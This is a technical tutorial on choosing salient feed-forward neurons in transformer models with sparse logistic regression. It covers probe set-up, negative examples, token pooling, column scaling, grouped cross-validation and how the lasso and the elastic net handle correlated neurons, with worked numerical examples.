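# Selecting salient feed-forward neurons with sparse regression, and what the selected neurons show about a classifier

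## Feed-forward neurons, probes and classifiers

Sparse regression is one way to look for the units in a neural network that carry a given piece of information. It starts with a set of labeled texts and the numbers that the network's units compute while processing each text. It then fits a formula that predicts the label from those numbers, under a constraint that gives most of them a weight of exactly zero. The units that keep a non-zero weight are the ones selected.

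Suppose the texts are 2,000 film reviews, half of them favourable, and the model is BERT-base, a text encoder with twelve layers. Each layer contains 3,072 feed-forward neurons, so averaging each neuron's activation over the words of a review gives 3,072 numbers per layer. The regression may keep ten neurons from one layer. There are about $2\times10^{28}$ ways to choose them, too many to try them all, so the regression needs a shortcut. The result is ten neurons, each with a weight, plus a constant. If the weighted sum correctly labels 90% of the reviews not used in the fitting, that accuracy supports only one of the several claims implied by calling these ten the sentiment neurons of BERT.

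### What a feed-forward neuron computes

A transformer, the architecture behind BERT and nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. This vector is called the hidden state, and the running total it forms across layers is the residual stream. In BERT-base, the vector has 768 coordinates. Each layer updates it first with attention, which moves information between tokens, and then with a feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*).

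Write $x$ for the vector that enters the feed-forward layer. A plain layer with $N$ neurons does the following:

- Neuron $i$ has an input weight vector $w_i$, as long as $x$. The layer takes the dot product $w_i\cdot x$ and adds a bias $b_i$.
- A nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns that number into the neuron's activation $a_i$. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GELU is a smoother version.
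- Neuron $i$ also has a second vector $v_i$, again as long as the hidden state. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, call it the output vector. The layer multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation, sums the results and adds a constant vector $c$.

$$a_i=\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad y=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,v_i+c$$

The model then adds $y$ to the hidden state. $N$ is typically four times the number of hidden-state coordinates, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and BERT-base has this ratio.

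Textbooks usually write the layer as two matrix multiplications with a nonlinearity in between. The sum is the same calculation, rearranged to show each neuron's own contribution, $a_i v_i$. This doesn't mean that single neurons determine what the layer does. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer and found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. They also translated each output vector, and the layer's total output, into a ranking of possible next tokens. In every layer, for at least about 68% of inputs, the top-ranked token for the total output was not the top-ranked token for any individual neuron's output vector.

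Most recent large language models use a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions. Each neuron now has two input vectors, $g_i$ for the gate and $u_i$ for the value that the gate scales:

$$a_i=\phi(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x),\qquad y=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,v_i$$

In SwiGLU, $\phi$ is the Swish function, $\phi(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$, and in GEGLU it is GELU. A gated layer needs three weight matrices instead of the plain layer's two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU still lowered log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out text from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

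A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron's can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If a SwiGLU neuron's gate dot product is 3 and its other input dot product is 2, its activation is 5.7 and the layer adds 5.7 times the neuron's output vector. If the 2 becomes −2, the layer subtracts the same amount. The two cases can correspond to quite different inputs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count every gated neuron as two features, one per sign. A linear regression on raw activations gives each neuron only one weight, which applies to both signs.

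### Why single neurons, and which neurons

Selecting individual units makes sense only if individual units are special in some way, and there is an argument that the coordinates of the hidden state are not. If we multiply everything the layers add to the hidden state by a rotation matrix $R$, and multiply the hidden state by $R^{-1}$ wherever a layer takes it as input, the two cancel and the model computes the same outputs as before (leaving aside a small complication from normalisation). But each coordinate is now a mixture of all the old ones, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything in particular.

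The same trick fails on feed-forward activations, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. Rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$, so the result depends on the axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they usually use the word "neuron" only for axes of this kind. A privileged basis encourages meaningful features to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

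The argument about hidden states also holds less well in practice than in theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked at a model with 1,280 hidden-state coordinates and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them took extreme values, which would not happen if the axes were arbitrary. When they trained models with random rotations inserted around the hidden state, the extreme coordinates disappeared from it and the models performed just as well. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to a side effect of Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time.

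Papers differ in what they mean by "neuron". A feed-forward neuron is one of the $N$ hidden units above, normally read after the nonlinearity. A hidden-state dimension is one coordinate of the vector that passes between layers. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi use the word for a single output dimension of any component, which gives a BERT-base layer 768 neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, explain both usages and follow the broad one. Their 9,216 "neurons" are hidden-state dimensions, 768 from each of twelve layers, and exclude the model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also calls hidden-state dimensions neurons.

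The first studies used "neuron" broadly, to include hidden-state dimensions. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (AAAI 2019), ranked the hidden-state dimensions of recurrent translation and language models by their weights in a regularised logistic regression. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the approach to transformers. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues probed feed-forward neurons for over 100 features in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Since 2025, studies have used larger models and focused more on behaviour. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, selected neurons that predict hallucination (confident false answers) in six models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) did the same for repetition and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what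 they want to hear.

### When one neuron responds to many things

A polysemantic neuron is one that activates for several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that a person would recognise. In a 70-million-parameter model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the phrase "prime factors" almost perfectly, but when they ran it over more text, it also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Overlap causes interference, but if most features are absent most of the time, the interference is rare enough for the extra capacity to be worth it. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all activate on "social security". Each also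 activates on many other things, but these differ between the neurons, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. When features outnumber neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that polysemantic neurons don't prove there is superposition, since they can have other causes. It remains an open question how much of an obstacle polysemanticity is, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for neurons as workable units.

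### The probe and the model it studies

The regression in the film-review example is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on another model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard notation. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat y$ and produces a representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a prediction $\hat z$ of some property $z$. Training $g$ does not change $f$. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear $g$ with at most $k$ non-zero weights, so the ten-neuron regression is a 10-sparse probe.

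What we can learn about $f$ from the success of $g$ depends on what $f$ is for. Researchers have applied much the same regression to three rather different objects.

A pretrained language model predicts the next token, and the researchers supply the label (French or not, true answer or false). Because the model makes predictions of its own, researchers can switch off a neuron and see whether those predictions change.

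A classifier can also be a frozen encoder with a probe on top. Blicharz and Grunwald used BERT this way to separate AI-written from human text. Their BERT was not trained for that task and has no output that means "AI-written", so the probe makes every such decision. To test the selected dimensions, they copied activations from one text into another and counted how often the prediction of a second probe, trained on all 9,216 dimensions, flipped. This test gives good evidence about what information BERT's hidden states contain and how the second probe weighs it, but it can't show that BERT uses that information, because no part of BERT ran after the swap.

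The third is a model fine-tuned as a classifier. Further training on labelled examples has changed the model's weights, and the model itself now outputs the decision. Blicharz and Grunwald contrast their set-up with one of this kind, a BERT detector of AI text in which Borile and Abrate looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to topic or style instead of authorship. A probe fitted to such a model is a second classifier, and it can disagree with the first. The probe might reach high accuracy from information that the detector does not use in its decision.

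### Four claims

Back to the ten sentiment neurons. The name could mean any of the following.

1. The set predicts the label. On new examples, a probe restricted to these neurons does well, and better than one restricted to ten neurons picked at random.
2. The set is unique. No other set of similar size does about as well.
3. The neurons have a stated meaning. "This neuron responds to praise" is a claim about everything that activates the neuron, including text unlike the reviews. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that picked out athletes by sport, and on wider text most of these turned out to respond to anything connected with the sport. The hockey one seemed to be a Canada neuron.
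4. The model uses them. Changing these activations changes the model's own output, in the direction that the claim implies.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose two neurons have identical input weights, so their activations agree on every text, but different output vectors. Only the first neuron's output vector affects later layers. A probe limited to one neuron reaches the same accuracy with either, so the data give no reason to prefer one over the other. Claim 1 is then true of both neurons, claim 2 is false, and claim 4 is true only of the first neuron. Neurons with identical input weights are presumably rare in real models, but strongly correlated neurons are enough to cause the same problem.

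The gap between claims 1 and 4 is an old worry about probes in general. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations.

Studies of hallucination in large models have tested separately whether selected neurons predict it, whether suppressing them affects the model's accuracy, and whether they are the only neurons that carry the information. Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of neurons suffice to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined this result and found that the selected neurons did predict hallucination, and that suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing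 random neurons did. But the selected neurons were not unique. The regression had picked representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question-answering datasets. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) found that selected neurons outperformed random ones from the same layers on the TriviaQA dataset, but that the advantage shrank as the sets grew, as expected if the signal is spread over many neurons. *NeuroActiSep* therefore treats its selected neurons as "efficient coordinates" for a compact predictor and does not claim that the information is found nowhere else.

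## Preparing the labels and the activations

The input to a sparse regression is a table. Each row is a text (or a single token), with a column of activations for each neuron and one column for the labels. The neurons the regression selects depend heavily on how researchers fill in this table, and a better method of fitting the regression usually can't make up for a badly built table.

### Negative examples

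Suppose we want the neurons that respond to politicians. The positive examples are politicians' names, but what should we compare them with? Gurnee and colleagues discuss two obvious options:

- Names of other people. A neuron for politics in general, which also activates on "The Democratic Party", separates these two classes as well as a neuron for politicians does.
- Random tokens. Hardly any random tokens name a person, so now a neuron for people in general will do.

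A natural fix is to include both text about other people and political text that names nobody as negatives. The closer the negatives are to the positives, the fewer rival explanations remain. For word pairs such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 snippets ending in the pair, 4,000 in which a different word followed "social", and 4,000 in which a different word preceded "security". For verb tense, they used only other verbs as negatives.

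Even carefully chosen negative examples cover only the alternatives that someone thought of. Shabalin and Piotrowski built the same kind of dataset for 1,500 word pairs, and probes on neurons reached a mean AUROC of 0.988. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) But as with the "prime factors" neuron, the problem appeared in a wider range of text, where the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the pair.

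Hallucination needs several kinds of negatives at once. For Gao and colleagues, the positive rows are activations on the answer tokens of false answers, meaning the words that state the supposed fact. The answer tokens of true answers serve as negatives, to exclude neurons that activate whenever the model states a fact. So do the remaining tokens of both true and false responses, to exclude neurons for syntax and neurons that are active throughout a false response. (The paper's printed label formula has true and false answers swapped, but its text is clear about which is which.)

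### Rare features disappear in averages

Another problem with random negatives is that they contain almost no rare kinds of text. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that picked out the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tokens it picks that are in titles) and recall (the share of title tokens that it picks). But when they counted the neuron's activations, fewer than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

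A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a million tokens include 1,000 in paper titles and 1,200 in section titles, and a neuron activates on all 2,200 and no others. The probing dataset contains the 1,000 paper-title tokens and 4,000 random others. On average, only about five of those 4,000 come from section titles, so the neuron has five false positives and an F1 of 0.998. On the full million tokens, it has 1,200 false positives and an F1 of 0.63. Class averages and histograms also hide the problem, since five tokens in 4,000 barely change them. Counting activations over ordinary text reveals it, and section titles can then go into the dataset as negatives.

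### Which tokens to read

A neuron has an activation at every token, so a film review gives each neuron several hundred numbers. Researchers can make each token its own row in the regression data, which suits labels for individual tokens, such as "verb". For a label that applies to the whole text, they usually use the activations at one token or pool them over many.

The usual single position is the last token. In a language model that predicts the next token, attention only runs backwards, so only the last token has access to the whole text. In BERT, Blicharz and Grunwald use the special marker at the start of every text, which also has access to the whole text. But a feed-forward neuron that detects the word "wonderful" activates at "wonderful", and probably not at the full stop that ends the review. Attention may carry the information to the full stop, where other neurons can respond to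 it. So a probe at the last token can find neurons that respond to the gathered evidence, but it will miss the ones that first detected it.

When the model generates its answers, researchers can also choose whether to read activations before the answer or during it. *NeuroActiSep* reads them at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its answer, and so does *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical question answering. If random sampling gives a correct answer on one run and a false one on the next, the activations at that token are identical, so no probe there can tell the two runs apart. At best it can estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong. The answer tokens do differ between runs, but to use them Gao and colleagues had to generate the answer and then have GPT-4o locate the words that state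 the fact.

*NeuroActiSep* also trained probes on the final layer's outputs at two positions, the last prompt token and the step that produces the last generated token. The prompt position gave the higher AUROC in all 24 comparisons (0.762 against 0.679 in one typical case), which shows that reading later isn't always better. But the last token of a response may not be part of the fact it states, so this doesn't settle how probes on answer tokens would have done.

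Pooling reduces a neuron's activations over a span to one number, usually the mean or the maximum. In a ten-token passage, a neuron with activation 0.5 on every token has the same mean as one with activation 5 on a single token and 0 on the rest. The maximum separates these two, but it can't separate the second from a neuron with activation 5 on every token. Gurnee and colleagues warn that averaging over French documents makes a neuron for French nouns hard to distinguish from one for French verbs, so they checked token-by-token activations to confirm that their French neuron was neither. The best pooling method varies by task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance content, using the last token's activation worked best for the environmental task and the maximum worked best for the other two.

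The order of operations also matters when using the maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a probe that computes a score at each token and then takes the highest score. The alternative is to take each neuron's maximum across tokens and then compute a score from those maxima. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 0) at one token and (0, 3) at another, and the probe adds them up. Scoring each token first gives 3. Taking the maxima first gives (3, 3), which scores 6 even though no token had those activations. The order doesn't matter for the mean if the score is linear, because the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activations.

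Whichever tokens are chosen, the choice should be the same for fitting and for use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes on hidden states at the last token, then scored every token and took the maximum. This was worse than scoring only the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. None of the probes was fitted on all tokens, so the loss is evidence against the mismatch between fitting and use, but little evidence about taking the maximum in general.

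### Which number to record for each neuron

In a plain layer, a probe can read either the pre-activation $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ or the activation $a_i$ after the nonlinearity. Gurnee and colleagues chose the activation because the layer's output is a weighted sum of activations, so the rest of the network can use such sums. ReLU, for example, turns pre-activations of −1 and −8 both into 0. A probe on pre-activations could use the difference between them, but later layers never receive it from this neuron.

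A gated neuron offers more values to choose from. In the earlier SwiGLU example, where the activation was 5.7 or −5.7, the gate half alone, $\phi(g_i\cdot x)$, is 2.9 both times. Vankadaru and colleagues call these gate halves "raw" activations. *NeuroActiSep* uses the activation minus the gate dot product. Subtracting the other dot product instead changed AUROC by at most 0.01 in its three models.

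We can handle the sign of gated neurons by splitting each column into two halves, $\max(a_i,0)$ and $\max(-a_i,0)$, which doubles the number of columns. Suppose a neuron is at 5 or −5 on texts with the label and at 0 on the others. If the two signs are equally common, a single weight on the raw activation is useless, but the two halves can each have a positive weight. Shabalin and Piotrowski fitted their sparse probes to halves like these. They also point out that, at high activations, the positive half responds most to inputs along $u_i+g_i$ and the negative half to inputs along $g_i-u_i$. These directions are roughly perpendicular, which is a reason to treat the halves as separate detectors.

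All of these quantities ignore the output vector $v_i$, so a neuron can have a large activation and still add very little to the hidden state. This is why some hallucination studies use CETT, which compares the length of the neuron's contribution with the length of the layer's whole output:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_i=\frac{\lVert a_i v_i\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}=\frac{|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

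Here is a layer with three neurons and a two-coordinate output:

| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Contribution | Length | CETT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (3, 4) | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −1.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.9, −1.2) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Whole layer | | | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | |

Neuron 1 has four times the activation of neuron 2 but less than half the CETT. CETT is only loosely a "share" of the output. The three values add up to 2.5 rather than 1 because contributions can cancel, and neuron 3 gets 0.75 even though its contribution points in the opposite direction to the layer's output, because CETT discards the sign.

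The name CETT covers several quantities. It originally stood for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", and Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, used it for a whole layer. They drop every neuron whose contribution is shorter than some threshold, then divide the length of what was lost by the length of the full output. In LLaMA-2 7B, they could drop about 70% of neurons at a CETT of 0.2. The per-neuron version above is the one Gao and colleagues use. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) expands the acronym differently and defines the score as $a_i\lVert v_i\rVert$. This version keeps the sign and doesn't divide by anything, so the scores in the example would be 1, 2.5 and −1.5.

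Vankadaru and colleagues found that CETT predicted about as well as the simpler gate halves, with AUROCs within 0.003 of each other almost everywhere. They standardised their columns before fitting, which helps explain the similarity. A neuron's $\lVert v_i\rVert$ is the same for every text, so standardising cancels it.

### Scaling the columns

Standardising means subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The L1 penalty grows with the size of the weights, and a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so without standardising it would be penalised more.

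For example, take 100 texts, half labelled +1 and half −1. After subtracting the means, neuron A is always at 0.1 or −0.1, and its sign matches the label on 90 texts. Neuron B is always at 2 or −2 and matches on only 60. (Their mistakes fall on different texts and are evenly split between the classes, which makes the columns uncorrelated.) To keep the arithmetic simple, we use squared error instead of logistic regression and minimise $\tfrac12\sum(\text{label}-\text{prediction})^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is neuron $j$'s weight. With uncorrelated columns, there is a standard formula for the solution. Let $s_j$ be the sum over texts of activation times label. Then

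$$|\beta_j|=\frac{\max(|s_j|-\lambda,\,0)}{\sum x_j^2}$$

where $x_j$ is the neuron's activation on each text. With $\lambda=30$:

| Neuron | Matches | $s_j$, raw | Weight, raw | $s_j$, standardised | Weight, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 0 | 80 | 0.5 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0.025 | 20 | 0 |

On raw activations, the regression selects neuron B, which is barely better than chance, and drops the good neuron, A. No value of $\lambda$ selects A alone, because B enters at any $\lambda$ below 40 and A only below 8.

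This happens with real data too. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) compared standardising features with dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. On one of the four datasets, the five features with the largest weights after standardising all got zero weight under the other method. In language models, the scale of activations often depends on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the cutoff for a layer's strongest activations grows about tenfold from early to late layers in Qwen 3, so a regression on raw activations from all layers favours late neurons. CETT reduces this bias by dividing by the layer's own output.

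However, standardising inflates neurons that hardly vary, and it still puts rare features at a disadvantage. Larsson and Wallin show that, for a binary feature that is on in a fraction $q$ of texts and has a given effect on the label, $s_j$ is proportional to $q(1-q)$ without scaling and to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ after standardising. Without scaling, a feature present in 1% of texts therefore has an $s_j$ about 25 times smaller than one with the same effect present in half of them. After standardising, it is about 5 times smaller. For the lasso, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation removes this disadvantage but makes the weights noisier. For the elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights, none of the scalings they consider removes it.

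### Keeping related texts together

Researchers test a probe on rows that they didn't use to fit it. They often do this by cross-validation, dividing the data into parts called folds and holding out each in turn. They must use only the training rows to compute the means and standard deviations and to select neurons. Even then, a random split can put very similar rows in both the training and held-out sets. If the film-review dataset has thirty reviews of one popular film, mostly favourable, a neuron that responds to the film's title will help on held-out reviews of that film but not on reviews of other films. A grouped split avoids this by keeping all reviews of a film in the same set.

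*NeuroActiSep* uses a dataset with several wordings of the question about each fact, so it keeps all wordings of a fact in the same fold. It pairs a question the model answered correctly with one it got wrong. The two questions are about different facts but the same relation, such as a country's capital, so that the type of question doesn't reveal the label. Pairs that share a fact also go into the same fold. Gurnee and colleagues took a milder precaution in their datasets about people, where no name occurs more than three times.

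Stratified splits differ from grouped splits. Blicharz and Grunwald stratified by label and domain, which gives every fold the same mix of news, books, reviews and other domains. This makes the folds comparable, but it also puts every domain in both the training and test data, so the test measures accuracy on new texts from familiar domains. To measure accuracy on an unfamiliar domain, they would have to group by domain and hold out, for example, all the news.

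## Selecting neurons with a sparse regression

Once the table of activations and labels is ready, choosing the neurons is an optimisation problem. Let $a_i$ be the standardised activations for text $i$, and code its label $y_i$ as +1 or −1. A linear probe gives each text a score, $w\cdot a_i+b$, and predicts the label from the score's sign. Logistic regression finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the logistic loss. A $k$-sparse probe adds a limit on the number of non-zero weights, written $\lVert w\rVert_0$:

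$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

A text with a large score adds almost nothing to the sum if the score has the right sign, and roughly the size of the score if the sign is wrong.

For a fixed set of neurons, this is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick to fit. Choosing the set is hard. There are about $2\times10^{15}$ ways to choose 5 of 3,072 neurons, and a computer that fitted a million probes per second would need about 70 years to try them all. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as the number of neurons grows.

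Choosing the neurons that best predict the label individually can miss neurons that help only in combination. Suppose that half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones are about comedies, and let $t$ be +1 for a comedy and −1 for anything else. Neuron P has activation $y+2t$, and neuron Q has activation $t$. Q alone doesn't help predict the label, and the best cutoff on P classifies 75% of the reviews correctly. But P − 2Q equals the label $y$, so the two neurons together classify every review correctly. A search that first discarded neurons unrelated to the label would lose Q.

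### The L1 penalty and exact zeros

The most common shortcut replaces the limit on the number of weights with a cost on their total size:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

Tibshirani (1996) named this method the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. The objective is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one. But it isn't obvious why penalizing the size of the weights should make many of them exactly zero rather than just very small.

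The reason is easiest to see with one neuron and squared error. Standardise the neuron and the label, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. Averaged over texts, the cost of giving the neuron a weight $\beta$ is

$$\tfrac12-r\beta+\tfrac12\beta^2+\lambda|\beta|$$

(Averaging puts $\lambda$ on the same scale as correlations. The earlier 100-text example used a sum and $\lambda=30$, which corresponds to 0.3 here.)

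Suppose $r$ is positive and the weight starts at zero. Raising it by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ reduces the error term by about $r\epsilon$ and increases the penalty by $\lambda\epsilon$. If $r$ is smaller than $\lambda$, this is a bad trade. Lowering the weight below zero is worse still, because both terms go up. So the best weight is exactly zero. If $r$ is larger than $\lambda$, the weight grows until the two effects balance, at $r-\lambda$. For either sign of $r$, the rule is

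$$\beta=\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\max(|r|-\lambda,\,0)$$

This is soft-thresholding. Tibshirani gives it as the solution for columns that are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and notes that Donoho and Johnstone had used the same rule on wavelets. If the penalty is on squared weights instead, moving a weight from 0 to $\epsilon$ adds a penalty proportional to $\epsilon^2$. This is negligible next to $r\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is tiny, so every neuron with any correlation gets a non-zero weight.

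The logistic loss has no such simple formula, but a similar comparison decides which neurons get in. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the current probe gives to the positive label, and let $z_i$ be 1 if text $i$ has that label and 0 otherwise. Neuron $j$ stays at zero as long as

$$\Big|\sum_i a_{ij}(z_i-p_i)\Big|\le\lambda$$

The left side measures how well the neuron lines up with the errors that the other neurons leave behind. So whether the lasso selects a neuron depends on which others are already in the probe.

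If $\lambda$ is large enough, every weight is zero. As we lower it, weights become non-zero one at a time (barring exact ties), and we can stop when $k$ neurons have non-zero weights. These may not be the best $k$ neurons, because the lasso solves a different problem from the one at the start of this section. But the lasso is faster. In simulations with 1,000 features, a standard lasso program took less than a second, while Bertsimas and colleagues' exact method, described below, took minutes, including the time to tune its settings.

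### Shrinkage and refitting

The lasso removes weak neurons, but it also makes the weights of the remaining ones too small. For example, suppose two uncorrelated neurons have correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 with the label. Without a penalty, these are also their best weights under squared error. With $\lambda=0.3$, the weights fall to 0.2 and 0.1. This makes the scores too close to zero, which in logistic regression means probabilities too close to 50%. The ratio of the stronger neuron's weight to the weaker one's also rises from 1.25 to 2, so some texts may get a different label.

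The usual remedy is to use the penalty only to choose neurons, then fit a new logistic regression on the chosen ones. Gurnee and colleagues do this after every selection method they test. This also makes the comparison fairer, because differences in accuracy then come from the choice of neurons and not from how much each method shrank the weights.

Shrinkage can also affect how many neurons the lasso keeps. Suppose we choose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out texts, without refitting. A $\lambda$ large enough to exclude every useless neuron also shrinks the coefficients of the useful ones a lot, so a smaller $\lambda$ may predict better even though it keeps some useless neurons. This probably helps explain the results of a simulation by Bertsimas and colleagues, in which 30 of 1,000 features determined the label. With enough data, both the lasso and their exact method found the 30. But when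 they chose the number of features by held-out accuracy, the exact method kept close to 30, while the lasso kept many more however much data it had.

On real data, the advantage of the smaller set is less clear. Bertsimas and colleagues also separated two types of lung cancer using the activity of 14,858 genes. The exact method kept 50 genes and the lasso 171, with AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.987. On a breast cancer dataset, the exact method kept 3 features and the lasso 10, but the exact method's error rate was 6.2%, compared with 2.7% for the lasso. The simulation was also built to have 30 correct features. We don't know that a transformer layer has a correct set of neurons for "favourable review", so it is harder to define when a method has kept too many.

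### Two correlated neurons

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with the label. All columns are standardised, and we minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{mean}\,(y-\beta_1x_1-\beta_2x_2)^2+\lambda(|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|)$$

Start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it:

1. At 0.60 or above, both weights are zero.
2. Just below 0.60, neuron 1 enters with weight $0.60-\lambda$.
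3. Neuron 1 now accounts for much of what neuron 2 could have predicted. Neuron 2's correlation with the remaining error is $0.58-0.95(0.60-\lambda)=0.01+0.95\lambda$.
4. Neuron 2 enters only when this exceeds $\lambda$, which happens below $\lambda=0.20$.

For any penalty from 0.20 up to 0.60, the lasso keeps neuron 1 and drops neuron 2. At $\lambda=0.3$, neuron 1 has a weight of 0.30, and neuron 2 is dropped because its correlation with the residual is 0.295, just below the penalty.

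Now exchange the two correlations, so that neuron 1 has 0.58 and neuron 2 has 0.60. By the same arithmetic, the lasso keeps only neuron 2 over the same range. A change of 0.02 in each correlation has reversed the selection completely. With 200 texts, the standard error of the gap between two such correlations is itself about 0.02, so a new sample of texts could easily produce this reversal. (How to measure that kind of instability is a separate matter, which comes later.)

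The lasso's selection is reasonable for prediction, because neuron 1 alone explains 36.0% of the variance in the label and adding neuron 2 raises this only to 36.1%. But neuron 2's zero weight doesn't mean it is unrelated to the label, since it explains 33.6% of the variance on its own.

The elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights, $\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2)$. Keep the L1 penalty at 0.3 and set $\lambda_2=0.5$. When both weights are positive, the minimum satisfies

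$$1.5\,\beta_1+0.95\,\beta_2=0.30,\qquad 0.95\,\beta_1+1.5\,\beta_2=0.28$$

The solution is $\beta_1\approx0.137$ and $\beta_2\approx0.100$, so the elastic net keeps both neurons. Here are the weights under each penalty:

| Penalty | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.103 |
| L1 of 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.051 |
| L1 of 0.3 | 0.300 | 0 |
| L1 of 0.3, correlations exchanged | 0 | 0.300 |
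| L1 of 0.3 and L2 of 0.5 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

To see why the squared penalty has this effect, imagine that the neurons were identical. We could give one of them a weight of 0.3, or give each a weight of 0.15, and the predictions would be the same. The L1 cost would be the same too. But the sum of squared weights is 0.09 in the first case and 0.045 in the second, so the squared penalty favours an even split. For neurons that are merely similar, subtracting one equation from the other gives

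$$\beta_1-\beta_2=\frac{r_1-r_2}{1-\rho+\lambda_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations with the label and $\rho$ is the correlation between the neurons. Without the squared penalty, when both neurons are in, the denominator is only 0.05, which turns a gap of 0.02 between the correlations into a gap of 0.4 between the weights. With $\lambda_2=0.5$, the gap between the weights is 0.036.

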